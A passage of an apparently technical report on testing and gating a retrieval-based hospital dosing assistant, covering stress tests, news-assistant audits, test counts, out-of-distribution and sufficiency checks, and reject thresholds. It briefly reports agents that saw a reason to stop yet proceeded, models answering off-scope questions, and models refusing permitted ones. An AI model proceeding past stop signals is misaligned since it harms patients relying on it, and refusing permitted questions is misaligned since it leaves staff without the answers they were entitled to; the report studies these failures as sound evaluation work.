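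The main results cover questions that a model answered correctly without a passage. The models switched to the wrong answer 29.3 percent of the time when given only the out-of-scope passage, and 75.4 percent of the time when given only the false one. Adding the gold passage reduced the rate to 0.9 percent for the out-of-scope passage, but only to 21.0 percent for the false one.

The out-of-scope passage matters for the dosing assistant because a children's dosing table can be accurate and well sourced but wrong for an adult. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether such a passage applied to the question, the models recognized only 62.4 percent of the mismatches. When given only a passage they had recognized as a mismatch, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3 percent of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved these errors, but mainly because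 they declined to answer, and it lowered accuracy even when the gold passage was provided.

### Frontier models

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) is the nearest counterpart to GRAB-RAG's misleading condition for frontier models. It let six of them search a small artificial internet. Placing one plausible false article at the top of the search results made their accuracy collapse, even though they had unrestricted access to true articles. The models did little extra searching and remained badly overconfident. In a case study of GPT-5, *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that fabricated evidence strengthened the model's belief in a false claim and changed the advice it gave. A single case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the results of *The Synthetic Web*.

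*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested how eight recent models handle missing information. The models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and could abstain. Each question had a second version in which a wrong option replaced the right one, so the correct response was to abstain. Every model abstained more often on the second version, but the average rise was only 5 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra.

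Astra's results show why testing both versions matters. It abstained on 63.0 percent of questions when the right answer was available and on about 74 percent when it wasn't, a difference of 11.1 points. Most of its abstentions therefore had nothing to do with the missing answer, but someone who ran only the second version would think Astra was unusually careful. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite fault and abstained on only 0.2 percent of questions when the right answer was available.

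*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, stop when something they find during a task means they should. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, stopping correctly in 79.4 percent of runs, compared with 67.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 48.5 percent for Kimi K2.5. In most of the failed runs, the agent had observed the reason to stop and went ahead anyway. For GPT-5.5, this happened in 28.1 percent of all runs. Better search wouldn't prevent these failures, because the agent already had the information.

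None of these studies repeats GRAB-RAG's four conditions on frontier models, so its 41.6 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for them. But the studies make it unlikely that only small models have the problem.

### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models recognize when they can't answer, using 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Training models to reason at length before answering made abstention 24 percent worse on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. Making models larger hardly helped.

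A model may have the relevant information and still not use it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution, yet don't abstain. This may be because training that rewards final answers teaches models to always give one, but that is a guess.

There seem to be no published AbstentionBench scores for 2026 models, so they have to be judged by other tests. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2 percent for Qwen 3.5 27B to 39.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort lowered abstention and model size made little difference, which agrees with the 2025 result.

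Newer models don't reliably do better either. In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5 stopped correctly in 73.2 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 scored lower. The scores move in steps of about one point, which implies roughly 100 runs per model, so the gap is five or six runs and could be chance. Still, the comparison shows no sign of improvement. The dosing assistant's builders should therefore repeat their stress tests whenever they change the model, even to a more capable one.

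### Audits of news assistants

Stress tests use evidence that the testers made or selected, whereas field audits put questions to working products and let them find their own evidence. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large field audit on news in which 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, examined ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

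The broadcasters asked the free versions of the assistants 30 shared questions in May and June 2025, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and asked them to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 anonymized answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context. According to the full EBU and BBC report, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. The 45 percent therefore includes answers with no significant accuracy problem, though people often quote it as the rate of false answers.

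The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent. They had the most trouble with fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

A field audit can't isolate the effect of how quickly the facts change, because those two questions also differ in other ways. If an assistant gives the wrong death toll, the search may have returned an early report, the sources may have disagreed, or the model may have misread a correct article. The journalists rated the answers without controlling the evidence behind them. They also worked for organizations with a stake in the outcome, although a second team checked the significant problems.

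The share of the BBC's own answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier round to 37 percent. In a press release on the study, the EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a full repeat doesn't seem to have appeared. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). However, a Polish readership research body replicated the study and presented similar results in January 2026, as Markowska (2026) describes in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

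Another audit, from February 2026, comes closer to separating causes. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions they wrote from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Four of the six scored above 90 percent. This is consistent with the broadcasters' study, because picking the right fact from five options is easier than writing a well-sourced answer. In a check on one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent on average when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

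The researchers also changed one thing at a time. Switching off web search lowered accuracy from between 89 and 97 percent to between 51 and 61 percent. For some questions, they altered a single fact, as a user with a faulty memory might. Four leading chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 percent on well-formed questions scored 19 to 70 percent on the altered ones. Similarly, a nurse using the dosing assistant might type a wrong weight into an otherwise sensible question.

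The researchers also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, using three language models as judges. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study, attributes 38.8 percent of errors to searches that found nothing relevant enough and 32.7 percent to answers drawn from a related source with different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. A team that tests only how its model reads passages will therefore miss failures to find the right source, which were the main cause of error in these products.

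*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a more encouraging field test, in which six chatbots handled 30 questions based on propaganda better than four search engines did. Well-known propaganda may be easier to catch than a small error in an obscure document, since other sites often debunk it. Few people outside a hospital would write about a misprint in its dosing protocol.

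### How many tests are enough

Suppose the builders test the assistant and see no failures. How much that proves depends on how many tests they ran. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the builders need enough tests that a system with a rate of exactly 1 percent would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

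0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The builders therefore need 299 tests without a failure to claim a limit of 1 percent, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the rate gives about the right number. If they decide in advance to allow one failure, they need 473 tests for the 1 percent claim.

In the GRAB-RAG results, Qwen under the abstention instruction answered none of 202 Natural Questions items and none of 330 HotpotQA items when the evidence was missing. By this formula, the true rate of answering could still be as high as 1.5 percent for Natural Questions and 0.9 percent for HotpotQA, so only the HotpotQA result supports a claim of less than 1 percent. The paper gives a range of 0 to 0 for both because it estimated uncertainty by resampling its own results, and resampling a set with no failures can't produce one.

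The 299 tests also have to be independent and typical of the questions the assistant will get. If the builders write 299 questions about only 30 protocols, and a fault in a protocol spoils every question about it, they have in effect run 30 tests. Finding no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 percent. *MisleadQA* handles this problem by sorting its 959 questions into 489 groups of related items and calculating uncertainty from the groups instead of the individual questions.

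### Combinations of conditions

A test result holds only for the conditions tested. The assistant's envelope has seven variables, and if each can be either good or poor, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Running 299 tests on each takes 38,272 tests. Even that isn't enough to support all 128 claims together, because if the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent in every combination, about six would still pass by luck. Keeping the chance of even one false pass below 5 percent takes 781 tests per combination, or almost 100,000 in total.

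Making one variable poor at a time while keeping the others good reduces the testing to eight sets, or 2,392 tests in total, but it misses interactions, where the effect of one condition depends on another. For example, the assistant withholds a dose when the formulary and the guideline disagree by more than 10 percent. Suppose the builders plant an error in the formulary in 299 tests and in the guideline in another 299, and the assistant withholds the dose every time. If both documents contain the same misprint, they agree, and the assistant gives the wrong dose, a failure that none of the 598 tests would reveal.

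Published experiments also show interactions between factors. In *MisleadQA*, the false passage misled models in 38.1 percent of cases when it came before the gold passage and in only 3.9 percent when it came after. The order made little difference for out-of-scope passages, so someone who tested it only with those would conclude that it hardly matters.

The effect of a conversation's wording can also depend on the evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measured how often models abstained after an earlier turn had stated a claim. When the assistant had stated it confidently, the model Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 points with neutral evidence, but by 14.3 points with partial evidence. With neutral evidence, an insistent user barely changed Gemma's rate but raised that of another model, gpt-oss, by 41.3 points. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, which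 counted a reply as an abstention if the model said it couldn't confirm the claim.

Builders can look for interactions between pairs of variables without testing all 128 combinations. For seven variables with two settings each, a standard statistical design uses only eight combinations. In one, every variable is good, and in each of the other seven, four variables are poor. For any two variables, each of the four pairings of good and poor appears in two combinations. At 299 tests per combination, the design needs 2,392 tests, the same number as changing one variable at a time, but it includes cases where both documents are wrong.

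When a combination fails in this design, four variables are poor at once, so the builders need further tests to find out which of them caused it. If one of the four crosses its limit, the assistant declines for that reason, which may hide a fault elsewhere. To avoid this, the builders should keep the poor settings just inside the limits where possible, or switch off the other checks during the test. The eight combinations also leave out some sets of three poor variables. The builders have to add any that the list of harms suggests could be dangerous, such as an old kidney test, a wrong weight and a drug with a narrow safe range.

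## Checking each question before it is answered

Stress tests show how often the dosing assistant fails under each condition, but not whether a given question from a nurse meets one of those conditions. The builders therefore need checks that run on every question. They can run the checks that need the least computation first, so that the assistant stops a question about a child before the search begins and a request with an empty weight field before the model writes anything.

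Each check relies on a proxy for whether the answer will be right, such as the age of a blood test or how unusual the patient is.

### Scope

The scope check tests whether a question belongs to the permitted uses, which for the assistant means asking for the dose of one formulary drug for one adult. Builders usually describe the permitted questions in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation, and rely on the model to refuse everything else.

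Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well that works. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose agents and ran 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in every role. In each of three languages, an agent received 50 questions that it should answer and 3,351 factual exam questions outside its job. It then received the exam questions disguised to resemble its own subject. The disguise didn't change their content, so the agent should still have refused. The table gives English results for the larger model from five of the six families.

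| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Across twelve models, a large and a small one from each family, the average refusal rate fell from 69.7 percent to 25.8 percent when the questions were disguised. Only Phi-4-mini refused disguised questions more often than plain ones, but it also refused a third of the permitted questions, so it may have been refusing many questions regardless of their content.

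The benchmark combines these rates into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate A and the average refusal rate R, or 2AR / (A + R). Qwen-3 (235B) and Mistral have similar scores, 77.8 and 80.0, but make different errors. If the assistant received 950 permitted questions and 50 disguised ones (illustrative figures), Qwen would refuse 9 of the permitted questions and answer 36 of the disguised ones, while Mistral would refuse 255 and answer 12. A hospital choosing between them needs the separate rates because Qwen's errors reach patients, while Mistral's leave nurses to get their answers by phone.

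Lei and colleagues found that reminding the model of its system prompt improved refusal by as much as 41 percent for Llama-3.3. They tested open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But exam questions have little to do with most agents' work. A question about a child's dose is much closer to the assistant's permitted use than a history question, and may be harder to refuse even when nobody has disguised it.

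The builders can handle some of these cases more simply by reading the scope from data instead of from the question's wording. The patient's date of birth is in the record, so ordinary software can compute the age however the nurse phrases the question. This doesn't help with questions that aren't linked to a patient, and it fails if the nurse has the wrong record open.

### Completeness and freshness

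Next, software checks the patient's record against the envelope. It looks for a value in each field the dose depends on and calculates how old each measurement is. If a value is missing or too old, the output lists it, so the assistant can ask for a new kidney test, for example, instead of just declining.

The required fields should depend on the drug. Weight is essential for a drug dosed per kilogram and irrelevant for one with a fixed adult dose. Requiring every field every time would hold up too many questions. Suppose the assistant always requires four fields, and each is present and fresh 95 percent of the time. If the gaps occur independently, only about 81 percent (0.95⁴) of questions pass. Nurses who are asked for more information on almost one question in five may start typing a plausible weight to get past the check. Software can detect a missing weight but not a plausible wrong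 one, so the check would have made the problem harder to catch.

A check on the age of information also has to use the right date. A kidney test has at least three dates: when someone took the sample, when the laboratory issued the result, and when the result entered the record. If a sample is 60 hours old but the result arrived 10 hours ago, a program that reads the arrival time will pass it under the 48-hour limit. Documents have the same problem, because copying a file to a new server can give it a new date even if nobody has reviewed it.

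This is probably the most dependable check in the sequence, because it uses no model and its rules can be inspected. But it cannot detect a false value with a recent date.

### Unfamiliarity

A question can be in scope, with a complete record, and still be unlike anything the builders tested. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognize such cases. A detector scores each input and flags it when the score crosses a threshold.

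One common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average while allowing for the way measurements usually vary together. A neural network first turns the input x into a list of numbers e(x), called its features. From the training examples, the builders compute the average features μ_c for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. The score is

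s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

The detector finds the nearest class and takes minus the squared distance to it, so a strongly negative score marks an unusual case.

Height and weight can stand in for the network's features. Suppose adult patients average 170 cm and 70 kg, with standard deviations of 10 cm and 15 kg and a correlation of 0.6 (illustrative figures), and treat them as a single class. If z₁ and z₂ are a patient's height and weight in standard deviations from the average, the squared distance is

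d² = (z₁² − 1.2 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.64

A patient who is 190 cm tall and weighs 100 kg has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 2, which gives d² = 5. A patient of the same height who weighs 40 kg has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −2, which gives d² = 20. Both are two standard deviations from the average in height and in weight, but the second patient's d² is larger because tall people are seldom that light. If heights and weights follow a bell-shaped distribution, a threshold of 9.2 flags 1 percent of ordinary patients. With this threshold, the check accepts the first record and stops the second, in which somebody probably mistyped the weight.

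The distance measures how unfamiliar a case is, not whether its record is correct. A patient who really is 205 cm tall and weighs 120 kg has a squared distance of 14.6, so the detector flags a record in which every figure is right. Another patient is 170 cm tall and weighs 110 kg, but the record says 70 kg. That record is exactly average, so its distance is zero, and the assistant calculates a dose for the wrong weight.

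Any method is also limited in how well it can learn to recognize the unfamiliar, because builders have examples of familiar cases but not of everything else. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable under several sets of conditions. They used the definition from the theory of probably approximately correct learning. Roughly, a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will almost certainly come close to the best result available to it in every situation within a stated range.

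One problem is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. An adult may weigh 45 kg, and so may a child. If a detector uses only weight and was trained only on adults, its training data don't show how many of the 45 kg patients it will be given are children, and the best decision depends on that number. Even complete separation between the two groups isn't always enough. Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors built from a standard type of neural network, the task without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. A form made of drop-down menus, for example, allows a finite number of combinations. With enough training data, every familiar combination eventually appears, and the detector can flag all the others. Continuous measurements always leave gaps between the training examples, and the data don't determine whether inputs in those gaps should be flagged.

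This result rules out a general guarantee that detection will work from familiar data alone. But the same paper gives conditions under which detection is learnable and argues that some practical settings meet them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that popular detectors don't measure unfamiliarity. A distance-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, but nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task doesn't need. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on dogs. The task hadn't required it to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar example a more suspicious score than a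 random familiar one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Other detectors use the network's uncertainty about which label to assign, but Li and colleagues object that this, too, does not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Uncertainty can be high for a photograph from the same source as the training data if it contains two familiar objects, and low for an unfamiliar object that strongly resembles one known class. In their tests of 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. In their one language experiment, a model with 96.3 percent accuracy on its own dataset accepted more than nine in ten examples from each of two other datasets at the same setting.

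The obvious fixes have limits. Larger models learn richer features, but in the hardest image test even the largest one left an error of over 5 percent that no detector using its features could remove. Adding an "anything else" class helps when the unfamiliar cases met in use resemble those used in training. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on outliers improved detection on most tests but lowered accuracy by over 10 points on familiar objects in unusual conditions. That loss matters for the assistant because the hospital would much rather get a correct dose for an unusually tall patient than have the case flagged.

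Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, so the rates may not carry over to a system that reads protocols. The argument still applies, because it depends on what training leads a network to learn. Distance checks are therefore useful mainly for catching very unusual cases, such as the 40 kg patient, and sending them to a person.

### Sufficiency of evidence

Once the search has returned its passages, the sufficiency check tests whether an answer to the question follows from them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that later work builds on. A context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if some A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

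Sufficiency is a stricter test than relevance. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the passage places him in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. Contradictory passages count as insufficient if they can't settle the question. The definition deliberately allows a passage with a false answer to count as sufficient, because a system in use doesn't have the true answer to compare it with.

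A language model can apply the definition fairly well. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult cases. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 87 to 96 percent.

Joren and colleagues used such labels to study what models do when the context is insufficient. Supplying passages made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without passages and 52 percent with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 percent to 18.6 percent. Yet the leading models also correctly answered between 35 and 62 percent of questions with insufficient context. Sometimes a model had learned the answer in training, sometimes the passage filled a gap in what it had learned, and on yes-or-no questions it could guess correctly by chance. These rates are for models from 2024 and will have changed since.

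Refusing every question with insufficient context would therefore lose many correct answers. The paper instead feeds the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence rating into a small statistical model that predicts errors, and the system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The next section covers where to set the cut-off.

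The value of those unsupported correct answers depends on who reads them. A lucky guess helps someone settling a trivia question, but a nurse who receives the right dose without a protocol behind it can't tell it from an equally unsupported wrong dose, and will have to call the pharmacist either way. The assistant therefore loses less by refusing on insufficient evidence than one would expect from the 35 to 62 percent.

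### Detecting evidence gaps before the model answers

A check that judges only the evidence doesn't need the model's answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* takes this approach, partly because asking the answering model to notice missing evidence worked badly. Twelve models of up to 32 billion parameters were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but they still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of such questions. They also refused up to 29.7 percent of questions that the documents did answer.

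The paper's method, RINSE, looks for three kinds of shortfall. Suppose the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. One component checks whether the passages cover every part of the question. Another checks whether any passage offers something that could be an answer, such as a year of birth. A small language model reads the passages together, because one may name the director and another give the date. The combined score for question q and evidence E is

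s(q, E) = Σ_r (h_r(q, E) − c_r(|E|) − μ_r) / σ_r

where h_r is the raw score from component r. The term c_r(|E|) removes the advantage a component gives to larger sets of passages, and μ_r and σ_r put the components on a common scale so that each has equal weight.

Sufficiency checks were hard to test fairly. On one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The same method scored 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the same passage. A high score on questions paired with random documents is therefore little evidence that a sufficiency check works.

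On harder pairs, RINSE ranked the sufficient evidence above the insufficient evidence 83.7 percent of the time across six datasets, compared with 74.6 percent for the best earlier method and 78.4 percent for a frontier model asked directly. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to run on every question. However, it still ranks about one pair in six wrongly, and almost one in three on its weakest dataset.

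The results on fabricated news are the most relevant to the assistant. No model could know those stories from training, and the model's memory likewise contains nothing useful about a hospital's local protocols. Four methods that judged sufficiency from a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely better than chance, while RINSE scored 0.773. Oddly, RINSE's coverage component alone scored 0.799, so the other two components made the method slightly worse there.

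### Conflict between sources

Passages that are each sufficient to answer a question can still disagree with each other. The envelope's 10 percent limit on the difference between doses is the simplest conflict check, but it works only when the claims are numbers in known fields. For free text, the check must determine whether two sentences can both be true.

*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) separates the check for misleading documents from the check for missing answers. It sorts sets of documents into three states: answerable sets contain the answer and nothing that misleads, unanswerable sets lack the answer, and distracted sets contain the answer along with at least one document that conflicts with it, negates it or diverts the reader to something else. A small classifier, the Sieve, first reads the question and documents, and stops the process if it estimates the probability of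 distraction at 0.5 or more. Otherwise the documents go to the Sage, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained either to answer from them or to report that they don't contain the answer.

The two stages give different signals, so the system can search again when a set is unanswerable and ask someone to look at the disagreement when a set is distracted. For the assistant, that could mean sending both doses to the pharmacist. The Sieve also saves time because rejected questions never reach the large model, and the pair ran up to 1.99 times as fast as comparable single-model systems.

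The largest accuracy gain Won and colleagues report across eight datasets is 69.4 percentage points over models without this training. A hospital shouldn't expect the same gain, because this is the best case and they generated many of the misleading documents by altering true ones. The Sieve was trained only on documents that replaced the right answer with a wrong one, though the tests included other kinds.

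By definition, a distracted set includes at least one document with the right answer. If the search returns two copies of the same misprint, the set doesn't meet that definition, and it doesn't fit the unanswerable state either, because the documents do contain an answer. The Sieve checks for disagreement and finds none, and the Sage's training doesn't cover rejecting a clear but false answer on which all the documents agree.

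A model's memory could in principle break the unanimity. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train a model with separate estimates of what its memory and the retrieved evidence support. They sort training questions into four categories, according to whether the model knows the answer from memory and whether the passages contain it. One added component sees the question with the passages and another sees the question alone. Each gives an amount of evidence e_k for each of the K = 4 categories, and the method converts these amounts into beliefs b_k and a remaining uncertainty u:

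b_k = e_k / S, u = K / S, where S = Σ(e_k + 1)

The beliefs and the uncertainty always add up to 1. This lets the method distinguish a component that has strong evidence on both sides from one that has no evidence, which a single confidence figure can't do.

For the conflict score, the method adds the beliefs for the two categories in which the passages contain the answer, giving "supported", and does the same for the other two, giving "unsupported". Let m_p and m_r be these totals for the component without passages and the one with them. The score is

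κ = m_p(supported) × m_r(unsupported) + m_p(unsupported) × m_r(supported)

Suppose the component with passages has 12 units of evidence for "supported" and 4 for "unsupported". Then S = 20, the beliefs are 0.6 and 0.2, and the uncertainty is 0.2. The other component has 2 and 4 units, so S = 10, its beliefs are 0.2 and 0.4, and its uncertainty is 0.4. The conflict is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.28. If the second component had no evidence either way, its uncertainty would be 1 and the conflict would be 0, so a lack of evidence doesn't count as disagreement.

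By this formula, κ compares two judgements about whether support exists, not the values 200 mg and 400 mg. *ERA* uses κ during training to give more weight to examples with high conflict and confident retrieval. The trained model then answers or abstains in the usual way. On a score that balances good answers against good abstentions, *ERA* beat the strongest rival in the study by 0.604 to 0.524 with one 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.545 to 0.465 with another. With the second model, though, it abstained on only 40.8 percent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 47.6 percent for the rival.

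A deeper difficulty with using *ERA* for doses is that Shin and colleagues train the model to answer from memory when it has learned an answer that the passages don't contain. That is sensible for general knowledge, but it falls outside the hospital's envelope because a dose from memory has no review date and no entry in the pharmacy's register.

Of the three 2026 methods, RINSE is the easiest to add to an existing assistant because it works on the question and passages and doesn't need to change when the builders replace the answering model. Sieve and Sage gives a reason for each refusal but requires training two models. ERA builds abstention into the answering model, so a new model needs new training, and staff have no separate decision to inspect. RINSE and the Sieve could also be used together, one to detect gaps and the other to detect disagreements. None of the three methods reliably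 catches a false protocol when no other passage contradicts it.

### The model's own uncertainty

The last check samples several answers and measures how much they vary before any of them reaches the nurse. If a model is guessing, its answers should differ between attempts. Variation is hard to measure, though, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words.

Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers first. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out the calculation. The system samples several answers to the input x, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The probability P(c) of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. With |C| groups, the semantic entropy is

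SE(x) = −(1 / |C|) Σ log P(c)

Suppose the assistant gives three answers to each of two questions, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 (illustrative figures). For the first question, all three answers mean 200 mg, so they form one group with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. For the second, the answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 mean 200 mg and the other means 400 mg. The groups have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and the semantic entropy is the average of −ln 0.6 and −ln 0.3, or 0.86. A measure that did not group answers by meaning would average over the three answers and give 1.40 for both questions.

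Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers are consistent, and they can be consistent but wrong. If the search returns a withdrawn protocol that gives 400 mg, all ten samples may give 400 mg, and the entropy falls close to zero. The same happens if the model learned a common error in training. Semantic entropy can catch arbitrary mistakes, where the model lacks the information it needs and gives a different answer each time, but poor information in a hospital often leads the model to repeat the same mistake.

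RAG makes matters worse, as Soudani and colleagues found when they tested seven uncertainty measures with two 7-billion-parameter models and three question sets. Adding any document, even an irrelevant one, lowered the models' average uncertainty. On a set of questions about less popular subjects, Mistral-7B's average semantic entropy was 5.66 with no document, 3.73 with an irrelevant one and 3.26 with the right one. The irrelevant document therefore produced about 80 percent of the drop that the right one did.

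They then wrote down five rules that a sensible measure should follow when a system adds passages:

1. If the answer stays the same and the passages support it, uncertainty should fall.
2. If the answer stays the same and the passages contradict it, uncertainty should rise.
3. If the answer changes from wrong to right, uncertainty should fall.
4. If the answer changes from right to wrong, uncertainty should rise.
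5. If the answer stays the same and the passages are irrelevant, uncertainty should hardly change.

No measure satisfied all five rules. The measures generally followed rules 1 and 3, but this means little because uncertainty falls in almost every case. Rule 4 covers the most dangerous situation, in which retrieval turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In those cases, with a standard search program, the average semantic entropy of the other model, Llama2-chat, fell from 4.15 to 3.55, indicating less uncertainty even though its answers had become wrong.

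To fix this, the paper multiplies the uncertainty by a factor that depends on whether the passages support the answer. In the best version, the factor is 1.20 when the old and new answers differ and the passages support neither, and 0.30 when the passages fully support only the new answer. With this adjustment, the AUROC of semantic entropy for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on one set of questions.

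But the rules assume that the passages are true and don't contradict each other. If someone has changed a protocol in the assistant's documents from 200 mg to 400 mg, the model answers 400 mg, the passage fully supports that answer, and the correction cuts the reported uncertainty by 70 percent. Although the repair improves the measure when the documents are good, it makes the measure more misleading when they are wrong. The two models are old and small, and larger ones may behave differently under the five rules, but consistency among any model's answers can't show that a protocol is still in force.

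### Which check catches which condition

Adding checks reduces coverage. If six checks each independently stop 2 percent of good questions, only 0.98⁶, or 89 percent, get through. The safety gained is harder to calculate because the checks tend to miss the same cases. Two independent checks that each missed 10 percent of bad questions would together miss 1 percent. But a recent, fluent protocol with a wrong dose passes the freshness check, counts as sufficient and makes the model's answers agree, so multiplying the miss rates would badly overstate the protection.

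The table applies to the assistant as described here. Degraded evidence still supports the right answer, so the best outcome in that column is to let the question through.

| Check | Complete | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | May refuse a permitted question | No effect | Catches questions the store was never meant to cover | Misses it |
| Completeness and freshness | May reject an old value that is still right | May reject usable evidence | Catches empty fields | Catches it only if the date gives it away |
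| Unfamiliarity | May flag an unusual patient | May flag garbled text | Unreliable | Catches only values that look odd |
| Sufficiency | Sometimes refuses in error | Should let it through | Main check for gaps in the passages | Misses a false passage that gives a clear answer |
| Conflict between sources | May mistake different wording for disagreement | May stop usable evidence | Misses it | Catches it if a true source is present too |
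| Model's own uncertainty | May flag a hard question | May flag it | Catches some guesses, but passages reduce the signal | Misses it if the model repeats the error |

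## Choosing when to answer, with a stated error rate

Suppose the builders have combined the checks into one confidence score between 0 and 1. They still have to choose a cut-off above which the assistant answers. If the cut-off is too low, more wrong doses reach patients, and if it is too high, nurses phone the pharmacist about questions the assistant could have answered. As before, all figures for the assistant are illustrative.

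### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) studied when machines that read printed characters should reject a character instead of identifying it. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the best system under those weights.

Let a wrong answer cost C_w, an abstention cost C_a and a right answer cost nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p)C_w on average. The assistant should therefore answer when

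(1 − p)C_w < C_a, or p > 1 − C_a / C_w

If the hospital considers a wrong dose 50 times as bad as a call to the pharmacist, the assistant should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is right, is above 0.98. At p = 0.99, answering is on average half as bad as calling, and at p = 0.95 it is two and a half times as bad. For a drug with a narrow safe range, the ratio might be 500, which raises the threshold to 0.998.

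The rule requires knowing only whether p is above a threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for abstaining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The threshold is then 0.8, so the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

But p still has to be on the correct side of the threshold, and language models' confidence is often far too high. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) found average confidence of 74 to 97 percent in open models with actual error rates of 3 to 80 percent, depending on the task. If the assistant reports 0.99 for answers that are right only 95 percent of the time, it will answer when it should abstain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance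 of errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes different thresholds for different classes.

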